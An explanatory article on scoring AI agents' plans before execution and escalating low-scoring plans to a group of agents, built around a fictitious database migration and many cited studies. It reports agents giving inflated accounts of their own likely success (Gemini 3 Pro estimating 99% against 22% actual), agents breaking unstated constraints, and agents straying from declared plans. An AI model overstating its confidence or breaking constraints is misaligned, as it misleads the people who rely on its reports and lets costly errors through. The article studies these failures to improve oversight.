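# Confidence scores for AI agents' plans, and when a doubtful plan should go to a group of agents

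## What a plan's confidence score measures and what it decides

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that chooses actions, such as calling tools or editing files, to reach a goal. Many agents begin by writing a plan, which is an ordered set of intended actions. The run is the full sequence of actions the agent then takes and the results it observes. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, given to the plan before the run begins, that estimates the probability that the plan will succeed if the agent carries it out alone.

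If a plan's confidence score is high, the agent goes ahead. If the score is below a set value, called the threshold, the system sends the plan to several agents to assess together. This hand-over is called escalation. In the group review that follows, those agents reach a decision by vote, debate, a judge or agreement. Reviewing every plan this way would multiply the work, but reviewing none would leave the agent's mistakes uncorrected, and some of those are expensive. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (LLM stands for large language model), note that agents now make costly bookings, modify databases and issue irreversible commands, while most research on measuring a model's uncertainty still deals with single questions and answers.

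### A database migration, from draft to decision

Suppose that a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new structure. The case is fictitious and its numbers are illustrative. The agent drafts five steps:

1. Back up the database.
2. Create the new tables.
3. Copy the records into them.
4. Switch the application over to the new tables.
5. Delete the old tables.

Nobody can undo the last step, even with the backup, because the backup lacks the changes customers made between the first step and the fourth. If the copying missed some of those changes, the old tables hold the only record of them.

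Before the agent acts, a scoring method gives the plan a confidence score of 0.7. The company has set the threshold at 0.8, so the plan goes to three other agents. One of them points out that the plan doesn't compare the copied records with the originals before the deletion. The group could approve the plan, reject it, or refer a question to the company. In this case it adds the comparison and sends the amended plan back to be carried out. If the plan had scored 0.9, the agent would have started the backup at once, and nobody would have looked for the missing check.

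Working systems can chain several such hand-overs. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant for price quotes in which each decision passes through at most three deciders, and the confidence of the earlier ones determines how many are used. All of the deciders choose among a few fixed options, which are much simpler than a plan.

The score decides only which route a plan takes. It doesn't show what is wrong with the plan or whether a group could fix it. It also doesn't measure how much the plan needs help, because two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ greatly in how much of the damage can be repaired. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to correct, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. For deciding when to step in, they recommend using the gain from intervening, which is the expected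 value of the outcome if someone intervenes minus the expected value if the agent continues. The confidence score is only one input to that calculation, so whoever sets the threshold has to account for the others.

### Four events a score might predict

A confidence score of 0.7 is meaningful only once someone specifies which event it predicts. The four possible events are easy to confuse: the agent can execute the steps, the steps reach the goal, the steps break no constraint, and no better plan exists.

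Classical planning, the branch of AI that describes actions by exact conditions and effects, defines most of this precisely. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) restates the textbook definitions. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold in the state produced by the earlier actions, and valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state. A migration plan that copied records before creating the new tables would not be executable. A plan that created the tables, copied the records and then stopped would be executable but invalid, because the application would still read the old tables.

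Whether a better plan exists depends on how cost is measured. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measures how far a valid plan's cost exceeds the lowest possible, as a fraction of the lowest. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, checks whether the plan is as short as the shortest that works. Kang had language models write plans for easy workflow problems, none of which needed more than eight steps, and checked the results with a symbolic planner, a program that searches for plans by exact rules. On the problems that had a solution, the strongest model (Llama 3.1 405B, now outdated) wrote executable plans in 91% of cases, valid ones in 85% and optimal ones in 69%. Giving every plan the same confidence score would therefore have matched the model's record at 0.91, 0.85 or 0.69, depending on whether the score was for the plan being executable, valid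 or optimal.

Some of this doesn't need a probability, because a program can check it. *LexiCon* (2025) describes a verifier that applies a plan's actions one at a time and rejects the plan at the first action whose preconditions fail or which violates a constraint. It then tests whether the final state meets the goal and compares the plan's cost with the optimum. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four models, on problems of 2 to 30 actions, ignored preconditions and missed the goal in most cases, and it advises designers to install validators of this sort. But such a checker needs a complete formal description of the world in which the plan will run, and hardly any company has a description that covers its database, its application and the people using both.

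Constraints can create the widest gap between how often agents reach a goal and how often they do so within the rules. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and judged completion and rule-keeping separately. When the instructions spelled everything out, the agents completed 77.0% of runs, and completed 76.5% within the rules. When the instructions left the constraints unstated, the agents completed 77.5% of runs, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded within the rules. A confidence score of 0.77 for reaching the goal could have been quite accurate in both conditions. An agent cannot obey a rule it has never seen, but it could have asked about constraints, and the user's loss is the same whether or not the agent knew the rule.

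Coding work shows a similar gap. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of its tasks but met every constraint on the checklist in only 19.0%, so it completed at least 24.6% of tasks with some constraint unmet. Avoiding forbidden actions doesn't show that an agent is competent either, since an agent that does nothing also avoids them. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, the model with the best record of avoiding forbidden actions (95.2%) ranked 14th overall.

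A successful plan should have to meet both requirements. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) uses such a measure, counting a task only if the agent completes it with zero violations. From here on, a plan succeeds if this agent, acting alone, reaches the goal within the constraints. A plan that takes a needless detour still succeeds unless the detour exceeds a time or money limit in the constraints.

The words "this agent" are needed because a plan's chance of success depends on how it is executed, and agents often stray from their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that, with a generic executor on three benchmarks, only 22–45% of runs kept the structure the agent had declared. Executors built to enforce that structure raised the success rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household, from 0.48 to 0.92. Straying is not always harmful, since an agent may notice a faulty step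 midway and repair it. The word "alone" is needed because the score has to describe what happens without escalation. If it already counted on the group's help, the plans that the group could rescue would score high and so would not be sent to the group.

Many published confidence scores rate something other than a plan. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains an agent to state at every step the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Earlier training methods rewarded confidence for matching the correctness of the current step, but Hathidara argues that "the correct step" has no clear meaning in long tasks because they can be completed in many ways. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) scores a proposed action on whether it will advance the task, and warns that an action can look reasonable without doing so. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) scores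 a run after it has finished.

A plan's confidence score comes before the run, so it can't draw on the evidence that a finished run leaves. With such evidence available, in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control robots, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged at the end of 68 of 75 attempts whether the attempt had worked.

### Calibration and discrimination

With the event settled, one can compare scores with outcomes to measure two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated when they match the rate of success, so that about 70% of the plans scored 0.7 succeed. Discrimination is how well the scores rank plans that succeed above plans that fail.

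A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for deciding which plans to escalate. Lin and colleagues give the example of a score that always equals the average success rate. If 70 of 100 plans will succeed and every plan scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 sends all 100 to the group, a threshold of 0.6 sends none, and no threshold picks out the 30 that will fail. If instead each plan that will succeed scores 0.95 and each that will fail scores 0.90, a threshold of 0.92 escalates exactly the 30 that will fail. But someone who read those scores as probabilities of success and set the threshold at 0.8 would escalate none. Escalation therefore requires discrimination, meaning scores that separate the plans that will succeed from those that will fail. It also requires calibration if the threshold is to be read as a probability of success.

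Real scores can be poorly calibrated and also fail to rank tasks by their chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success on 100 programming tasks before, during and after the work. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work averaged 99%, but its actual success rate was 22%. The estimates also barely separated the tasks it solved from those it failed. When a solved task was paired with a failed one, the solved task had the higher estimate in about 53% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing every estimate with 22% would have fixed the calibration but wouldn't have helped the company in the example above decide which jobs to escalate. The agent based these estimates on the task description, with no written plan to inspect, so they are only indirect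 evidence about how well agents score plans.

### Where the doubt comes from

The migration plan's confidence score of 0.7 leaves a 0.3 chance of failure, and the remedy depends on the source of the doubt. Some of the doubt may concern what the user wants. For example, the instruction doesn't specify whether accounts that customers closed years ago should be moved to the new tables or dropped. Some may come from missing knowledge, such as whether the new tables accept dates in the old format, which the agent could check in the documentation. And some concerns how the tools and the environment will behave, such as whether the copying will finish overnight while customers keep using the application.

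Lin and colleagues match each source of doubt with a response. When a request is underspecified, the agent asks for clarification. When it lacks knowledge, it looks the fact up or defers to someone else, and when it doubts its tools, it uses verification and repeated queries. They add two sources of doubt that arise during the task: early errors that carry over into later steps and false agreement among agents.

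Other agents can reduce the doubt about date formats if one of them knows the answer or has a tool to find it. But agents with similar training may share the same gap, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that discussion raised confidence even in groups that were wrong. The other agents can't know what the company wants done with closed accounts, but they can help by noticing that the question is open and sending it back. A trial on a duplicate of the database would be a better guide to how long the overnight copy takes than three agents' opinions.

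Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a version of this distinction into an agent. Before each action, a language model proposes several readings of what the user wants (five, in the tests) and estimates, under each reading, how likely each possible next action is. If different readings lead to different actions, the system asks the user. If the readings agree but the choice of action stays open within each of them, the system consults tools that can read the environment without changing it. The arithmetic uses entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads. Write $p_k$ for the distribution over next actions under reading $k$, and $\bar p$ for the average of the $K$ distributions. Then

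$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt about the user's wishes}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt about the world}}$$

In the migration, the next action is to copy everything if the request means keeping closed accounts, or to filter first if it means dropping them. This disagreement appears in the first term, and the company is asked which it meant. The sum measures doubt about the next action, not the probability that the whole plan will succeed.

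On 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test, with a small model as the agent, this routing raised success from 17.4% to 28.2%. A version that could only ask the user reached 25.2%, and one that could only consult tools reached 22.9%. The lead over asking alone is slight for so few tasks. Li and colleagues' count of events in τ-bench is more informative. Of 19,022 events, 89.1% concerned information about the world and 10.9% concerned information from the user. "The world" includes both missing facts and the state of the tools, and customer-service agents have unusually good records to consult, so the proportion may not carry over to database work. Still, it suggests that a lookup will often be a better first response to a low score than a discussion.

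All of this assumes that the agent can tell which kind of doubt it has. The evidence on this is discouraging, though it comes from question answering rather than planning. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models tend to label a query ambiguous and seldom report that they lack the ability to answer it. This mistake can lead to the wrong remedy. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarifying a question had little effect when the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

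A worse problem is that an agent may not notice that it lacks information. Huang and colleagues estimated how often their agents would have succeeded if they had been given complete information whenever they asked for clarification. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with the goal left out, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with the constraints left out, because the agents rarely asked. If the company must keep its old tables for an audit and nobody has told the agent, the fifth step of the migration gives it no reason to lower the score.

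## Ways to score a plan before it is carried out

Before a plan is carried out, evidence about it can come from the model that wrote it or from outside sources. The model can state how confident it is, and its word probabilities, repeated drafts and internal activity may also indicate doubt. Outside evidence comes from rule checkers, trial runs, other models and records of earlier plans.

The methods that rely on the model itself were developed for question answering, and researchers have seldom tried them on plans. Of the 120 papers Lin and colleagues collected, four apply sampling to planning, and none applies stated confidence or token probabilities to it. We therefore often have to infer how a method would fail on a plan from the way it calculates its score, without measurements to confirm the inference.

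### Asking for a number or a grade

Asking the agent for a score takes the least computation, because it adds only a few words to the agent's reply. Hathidara has the agent write an integer from 0 to 100 in a tag beside each action, and a program divides it by 100. If the tag is missing or garbled, the program records 0.5. At the migration's threshold of 0.8, such an error would send the plan to the group, while at a threshold of 0.4 the plan would go ahead without a real score.

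A bare number leaves the agent to decide what 70 means. A rubric attaches a description to each grade. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, a method for organising debates among agents, use five grades:

| Grade | What it should mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent is mostly guessing or cannot solve the problem |
| 2 | It has a clue or part of an argument, but other answers remain plausible |
| 3 | Its reasoning supports the answer, but a real doubt or an unchecked step remains |
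| 4 | It has completed and checked its reasoning, and only slight doubt remains |
| 5 | It has verified every necessary step and excluded every plausible alternative |

The prompt also includes a warning against choosing 4 or 5 by default. Feng and colleagues tested this method on questions with one right answer, and the rubric would need rewriting for plans. Grade 5 requires the agent to exclude every alternative, but a migration can have several good plans, so a good alternative is no reason for doubt. It also requires the agent to verify every step, and nobody can verify before the run that the overnight copy will finish by morning. A rubric for plans would work better if it required the agent to state which preconditions it has looked up and which it has assumed.

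Even checking is an unreliable sign of a good plan. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), which has models plan routes through a grid world, the failing responses contained more checking than the successful ones, though this comparison relies on counts of words such as "check", a rough measure of verification. Still, an agent that scored its plans by how much checking it had done could give high scores to some of its worst ones.

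A grade is also not yet a probability. Feng and colleagues rescale grade $c$ to $(c-1)/4$ when they report averages, so a 4 becomes 0.75, but this doesn't mean that 75% of plans with grade 4 succeed. In the debates, they use grades mainly to hold back criticism from unsure agents. Above a cut-off, a higher grade brings no further advantage, because they consider confidence "informative as a filter but unreliable as a sole selector". Escalation depends on the high grades as well, because a plan with a high grade runs without review.

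The timing of the question matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) distinguishes the confidence a model states after answering from the confidence it states before attempting a task, and notes that researchers have studied the latter much less. A plan's score falls between the two, because the agent has a text to inspect but no result. A system can ask for the score in a separate turn once the plan is complete, which requires a second reading. Mao, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs*, do this when models label social-media posts, and found that separate scores for each label distinguished right decisions from wrong ones far better than one score for the whole response. If plans behave the same way, it would be better to ask about each step, though someone would then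 have to combine the scores.

### Reading the word probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each token before choosing it. If a plan has $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, two simple scores are the geometric mean and the weakest token:

$$c_{\text{mean}} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big), \qquad c_{\text{min}} = \min_i p_i$$

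Simply multiplying the probabilities is less useful, because the result is the probability of that exact wording and shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

Suppose that the agent writes every token of its migration plan with probability 0.99 except one. The exception, at 0.30, is the word "after" in the instruction to switch the application over after the copying ends. The scores then depend on how much other text surrounds that word:

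| Length of the plan | Product | Mean | Weakest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 200 tokens | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

If a plan's score is the mean probability the model assigned to each word, one low-probability word barely lowers the score of a long plan made up mostly of routine phrases. Such a plan can therefore score close to 1 even if the model assigned a low probability to the one choice that mattered.

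Scoring a plan by its least probable token keeps a doubtful choice from being averaged away, but it treats trivial and important choices alike. If the model divides its probability between "copy" and "transfer", the score drops although the two plans are the same, and a longer plan has more places where this can happen. FLARE looks up information whenever any token in the next drafted sentence falls below a set probability. A false alarm there leads to only one extra search, which takes far less work than the group review that a false alarm would trigger in escalation.

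One remedy is to score only the parts where the agent makes decisions. In *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, a thesis proposal on agents that use tools, Mao (2026) suggests splitting the agent's reasoning into planning, choosing a tool and filling in the tool's arguments, and computing a confidence score for each. When Mao and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, it was usually near zero for the final answer line, because that line only repeated what the reasoning had already settled. Similarly, when an agent deliberates at length before writing out its plan, its uncertainty may show up in the deliberation but not in the plan.

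Mao reports that when Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered two sets of reasoning questions, the score that averaged over all tokens had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy. That gap was 14.0% on one set and 12.6% on the other, compared with 19.0% and 21.2% when the score used only the final token, and 16.9% and 17.6% when the model rated itself. These figures measure calibration, so they don't show which score would rank good plans above bad ones.

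Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to collect, since the model computes them anyway, but some commercial providers don't release them. They also reveal little about missing steps. The migration plan's real fault is that it has no comparison between the third and fourth steps. If the model had given some weight to writing a comparison there, the first word of the fourth step might have a slightly lower probability. If it had given a comparison no weight, the omission would not lower any token's probability.

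### Asking the model to judge its own plan

Word probabilities can also express a judgement of the plan. The system puts the finished plan into a new prompt, asks whether it will succeed, and allows only the answers "true" and "false". It then reads the probabilities of the two words:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}$$

This method requires one more reading of the plan, and the score estimates whether the plan will succeed rather than how it is worded. Its usefulness depends on whether a model can tell its good plans from its bad ones. Several studies have tested that ability, but they recorded only the model's verdict, not the probability the model assigned to it.

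The early results were poor. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) had a model judge 100 plans for Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about rearranging blocks. The model approved 92 plans, but only 54 of those were valid. An approved plan had a 59% chance of being valid, compared with 55% for the whole set, so the model's approval added almost no information.

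*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts on plans with those of VAL, a program that checks plans by exact rules. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones. When the names of the actions and properties were disguised, it accepted 2 of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. A system that escalated every plan GPT-4 rejected would have sent 495 of those 500 plans to the group.

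When GPT-4 criticized and revised its own plans for up to 15 rounds, its success rate on ordinary Blocksworld rose from 40% to 55%. On the disguised version, its success rate fell from 4% to zero because it kept discarding the few correct plans it wrote.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect such failures. Checking a plan need not be easier than writing one for a system that works by recalling text similar to what it has seen, because such a system does neither task by following the rules. The common assumption that checking is easier comes from the theory of computation.

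In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results with models from October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it criticised and revised its own plans without an outside checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. The gain on a hard delivery problem was smaller, from 18.9% to 32.8%, and Gemma-2 27B, a weaker model, didn't improve on Blocksworld.

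Bohnet and colleagues gave their critic a prompt that listed every action's preconditions and effects. They told the model to go through the plan in order, checking each action and writing out the state that followed. They regard this as essential, and argue that planning differs from general reasoning because the problem supplies rules for checking each step. When they took the majority verdict of five such critiques, the results came close to those with a perfect checker. The share of the five critiques that approve a plan could serve as a confidence score, but they used only the majority verdict.

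The newer models may account for part of the difference, so the older error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The more useful lesson for escalation is to have the model trace the plan's effects before it answers "true" or "false". It is uncertain how much that would help with the migration, because the company has no such list of preconditions for its live database.

### Comparing several drafts

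A system can also have the agent write the plan several times, with some randomness, and use the agreement among the drafts as the score. This is simple for labels. Mao and colleagues draw five further responses and calculate the share that contain the same label. To score plans this way, the system's designers must first define when two plans count as the same.

For example, ten drafts of the migration plan might all be worded differently. If the system compares their text, each draft matches only itself and scores 0.1. If it compares the state in which each draft would leave the database, seven drafts match because they all put every record in the new tables and remove the old tables. Two drafts keep the old tables, and one leaves out the closed accounts. The agreement score for the largest group is now 0.7, and the entropy falls from 3.32 bits to 1.16 bits because most of the apparent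 uncertainty came from differences in wording.

The score of 0.7 applies only to the seven drafts that share the same end state. If the agent intends to carry out the draft without closed accounts, the score is 0.1. A program can determine the end states if it has a formal description of every action. Otherwise, another model has to judge whether two drafts lead to the same end state, and comparing ten drafts in pairs takes 45 judgements. Drafting ten plans and sorting them by end state can take more work than sending one plan to three reviewers.

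Grouping by end state removes differences in wording and in the order of steps, but several good plans can still look like uncertainty. Suppose the company would be equally happy to delete the old tables or archive them. If five drafts delete them and five archive them, agreement is 0.5, although every draft would satisfy the company. A question with one right answer doesn't have this problem, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. When scoring plans, the system should group two end states together whenever both meet the goal and the constraints. But deciding that requires knowing what counts as success, which is much of what the score was supposed to estimate.

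Agreement can also be misleadingly high. All ten drafts might agree perfectly because they all omit the comparison of records. The example also uses the intended end states, which a faulty copy would not produce.

Stechly and colleagues found that choosing the most common plan helped little on Blocksworld. The most common of 15 plans GPT-4 wrote for each problem was right on 42% of problems, compared with 40% for a single plan. Using VAL to pick out a valid plan from 15 attempts raised success to 68%. On roughly a quarter of the problems, GPT-4 could write a valid plan within 15 attempts but didn't write it most often. The study tested voting as a way to choose a plan, and GPT-4 may still have been right more often on problems where more of its plans agreed, but the result gives little reason to trust the share of votes as a confidence score.

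### Classifiers on internal activations

While a model reads a plan, its network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A classifier can learn to predict success from them. The developer collects past plans with known outcomes, records the activations $h$ at the last token of each plan, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for plans that succeeded and low for plans that failed. Scoring a new plan then takes one reading and a short sum. The expense lies in the labelled plans, and the method is open only to those with access to the network's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack.

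This approach is attractive because a model's internal activity may contain signs of doubt that are missing from its written output. Lin and colleagues cite evidence of this from question answering, as well as a method that uses internal activity to detect a wrong choice of tool before the call. But choosing one tool is much simpler than writing a plan. A classifier trained on whole plans could learn to recognise hard tasks instead of faulty plans. It would then give a careful migration plan and a careless one the same score. To check for this, a developer would have to test the classifier on good and bad plans for the same task.

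### Checks from outside the model

A rule checker such as VAL, which *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) uses, either accepts a plan or returns an error, so it gives no probability. Kambhampati and colleagues build their LLM-Modulo design around such checkers. The language model proposes a plan, and outside critics each check a different aspect of it. If they object, the model uses their objections to propose another plan, and this repeats until they have none. The final plan is guaranteed correct only in the aspects that sound critics check, and the system can't return a good plan that the model never proposes.

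This design can improve results substantially. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld problems in one attempt. Success rose to 60% when VAL's feedback was only that a plan was wrong, and to 87% when the feedback included the first error. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) applied the design to travel itineraries, with checks for hard constraints and common sense. Ten rounds improved GPT-4o's results by 15.56% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 20.56%.

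For escalation, these checks work better as a gate before the score than as the score itself. If a checker finds that a plan deletes the tables before backing them up, the agent can correct the order at once without a group. The share of checks passed is also not a probability of success, since a plan that passes nine checks out of ten will fail if the tenth was for an essential precondition. Once a plan has passed every available check, the score should estimate the risk that the checks don't cover.

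Tracing a plan's actions catches errors that are hard to see in the text. In one example from *LLM-BabyBench*, a model had to plan a route to a ball on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. It wrote 23 actions when 20 were enough, and the agent following them finished eight cells from the ball. The agent had failed to reach the position from which the later actions were supposed to start. Running the plan in a simulator first would have revealed the error.

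A dry run tests a software plan on a duplicate of the system, which someone must first build. The result is reliable only if the duplicate behaves like the live system. If a company rehearsed a database migration on a copy that no customer was using, every record would arrive in the new tables because nothing would change during the copying. The rehearsal would succeed, but the live migration could still lose changes that customers made while it ran.

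A planner can also write tests along with the plan, as in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), where it writes one for the result of each subtask. These tests generally caught more faulty work than generic checks did, but they sometimes rejected more correct work too, especially on two programming benchmarks. Because they examine results, they can help score a plan beforehand only if someone runs the plan on a trial copy.

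When nobody can write exact rules or build a trial copy, a second model can act as a critic and grade the plan. This takes one call, and a critic from another developer might not share all the planner's mistakes. But the studies of self-verification used the same model as planner and critic, so they don't show how much a different critic would add. A model's criticism also needs checking. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4, when criticising plans, often misjudged whether an action's preconditions were met.

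The system can estimate a plan's chance of success more directly by finding the most similar past plans and using their success rate as the score. If 14 of the 20 most similar migrations succeeded, the score is 0.7. With only 20 cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/20}$, or about 0.10, so the score isn't clearly below a threshold of 0.8. Using more cases reduces that error but brings in less similar plans. Plans with similar wording can also differ in an important way, such as whether a migration includes a comparison step.

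Robotics has a way of combining the model's opinion with outside evidence. SayCan, which Lin and colleagues describe, chooses a robot's next action from a fixed set of skills. A language model scores how relevant each skill is to the instruction, and a separately trained function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the robot's present surroundings. SayCan multiplies the two:

$$\text{score}(\text{skill}) = \text{relevance to the instruction} \times \text{chance of success here}$$

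Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill and no sponge is within reach. "Pick up the sponge" might have a relevance of 0.8 but a chance of success of 0.1, for a product of 0.08. "Find a sponge" might have 0.6 and 0.9, for a product of 0.54, so the robot goes to look for one. The product ranks the skills, but 0.54 isn't the probability that the spill gets cleaned up. To score a software plan, one could similarly estimate each tool's chance of success, for example from its record in similar conditions.

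### High confidence without the necessary information

A plan can be coherent and executable and still fail because the agent lacks a fact the plan depends on. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this "epistemic miscalibration in planning" in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*. In their example, an agent plans to consult a tool, and the tool returns a valid response with no error message at any stage, but the response doesn't contain the evidence the task requires. They distinguish the agent's judgement of a plan, given the information it has, from whether the plan would hold up given all the facts, and the agent has access only to its own judgement.

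Most of the methods that rely on the model can fail when the agent lacks a fact that its plan depends on. Suppose that the new tables don't accept dates in the old format and the agent has never looked this up. It can give its plan a 4, meaning slight doubt. The instruction to copy the records is a stock phrase, so its tokens have high probabilities. If the agent judges its own plan, it still lacks the missing fact, and ten drafts can all assume that the old format works.

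Wang and colleagues try to expose such gaps by having agents with different information grade the same plans. Their system has three agents, all running on the same model. One remembers the plans whose results fell short, another remembers those whose results were satisfactory, and the last keeps the full history. In each round the system drafts nine candidate plans for the next step. Each agent $i$ gives plan $k$ a feasibility grade $e_i(k)$ from 1 to 5, and also predicts the grades that the others would give, with average $\bar e_{-i}(k)$. The system then selects the plan with the highest value of

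$$C(k) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big[\ln e_i(k) - \ln \bar e_{-i}(k)\big]$$

A high $C$ means that agents rate a plan above what they expect from the others, which is different from agreeing on it. Wang and colleagues describe $C$ as a measure of how consistently the agents favour a plan, which doesn't quite match the formula. If every agent grades a plan 5 and predicts 5 from the others, $C$ is zero. If every agent grades another plan 3 and predicts 2, $C$ is 0.41, and the system ranks this second plan higher.

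The whole system raised average success from 36.5% to 46.3% across six sets of questions, most of which required searching for information. Wang and colleagues compared it with averaging the agents' grades on four sets, and it did better on three of them. The largest difference was 61.0% against 50.7%. The system also keeps a memory of cases in which the planner's favourite differed from the selected plan, and uses it to guide later planning. Without that memory, the selection rule improved results slightly on one of four sets, changed nothing on another, and made them worse on the other two. The tests judged plans only by the final answers to questions with one right answer, and each plan covered only the next step.

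The results don't show that $C$ works as a confidence score for a complete plan, and the method takes six grading calls per round. A way to apply the idea with less computation is to have the agent list the facts each step depends on, mark the ones it has observed, and look up the rest before anyone scores the plan. For the migration, the list would include the date format but would miss an audit rule that nobody had mentioned to the agent.

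## From confidence in each step to confidence in the whole plan

When each step of a plan has its own confidence score, the system has to combine the scores into one for the whole plan. The simplest way is to multiply them. The result is correct if the step scores are accurate, the steps succeed or fail independently, and the plan succeeds exactly when every step does. Under these conditions, even a small risk at each step can make a long plan likely to fail. If every step has a 99% chance of success, a plan of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a plan of 50 steps about 61%, and a plan of 100 steps about 37%.

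### The range that five step scores allow

Suppose that a scoring method gives the steps of the database migration these probabilities of success: 0.97 for the backup, 0.95 for creating the tables, 0.90 for copying the records, 0.92 for switching the application over and 0.99 for deleting the old tables. Their product is

$$0.97 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.92 \times 0.99 \approx 0.755$$

This is below the company's threshold of 0.8, so the plan would go to the group. But with the same five probabilities, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.90, depending on how often the failures occur in the same run.

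To see why, imagine 100 runs of the plan. The backup fails in 3 of them, creating the tables in 5, the copying in 10, the switch in 8 and the deletion in 1. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the 10 runs in which the copying fails, and the other 90 runs succeed. A plan can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. If no two failures share a run, they ruin 3 + 5 + 10 + 8 + 1 = 27 runs, and 73 succeed. For any number of steps with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

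$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The product is close to the lower bound because independent failures seldom coincide when each is rare. If the step probabilities are right, the product of 0.755 can be too low by as much as 0.145 but too high by at most 0.025. In this example, multiplying is therefore more likely to cause a needless review than to let a bad plan through.

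The product also depends on how finely the agent divides the work. If it splits the copying into five smaller steps and scores each at 0.95, their product is 0.77 instead of 0.90, although the work is the same.

The bounds apply only if the plan succeeds whenever all its steps do. The whole plan's earlier score of 0.7 is below 0.73, so it and the step scores can all be right only if the plan sometimes fails even when every step works. For example, the deletion could go smoothly but break an audit rule. No step score covers that risk, so multiplying the step scores leaves it out.

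### When steps fail together

For two steps, a formula shows how much the link between them matters. Lin and colleagues give it as

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes and $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome of step $i$. The correlation is positive if the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and negative if one tends to fail when the other succeeds. For the copying (0.90) and the switch (0.92), the product is 0.828. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed rises to 0.869. With three or more steps, knowing the correlation between every pair is no longer enough to determine the chance that all of them succeed.

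Even perfectly calibrated step scores don't solve this problem, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin toss. Suppose a plan has two steps, which both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A score of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the plan succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The step scores are still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the plan never succeeds.

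A different product is exact however the steps are linked. It multiplies each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ succeeded})$$

In the migration, the switch's score of 0.92 is an average over runs in which the copying worked and runs in which it didn't. Suppose the switch succeeds in 97% of the runs with a good copy and 47% of those with a bad one. The average is still 0.92, but the chance that both steps succeed is 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873, not 0.828. A system should therefore ask an agent how likely each step is to work if everything before it has worked.

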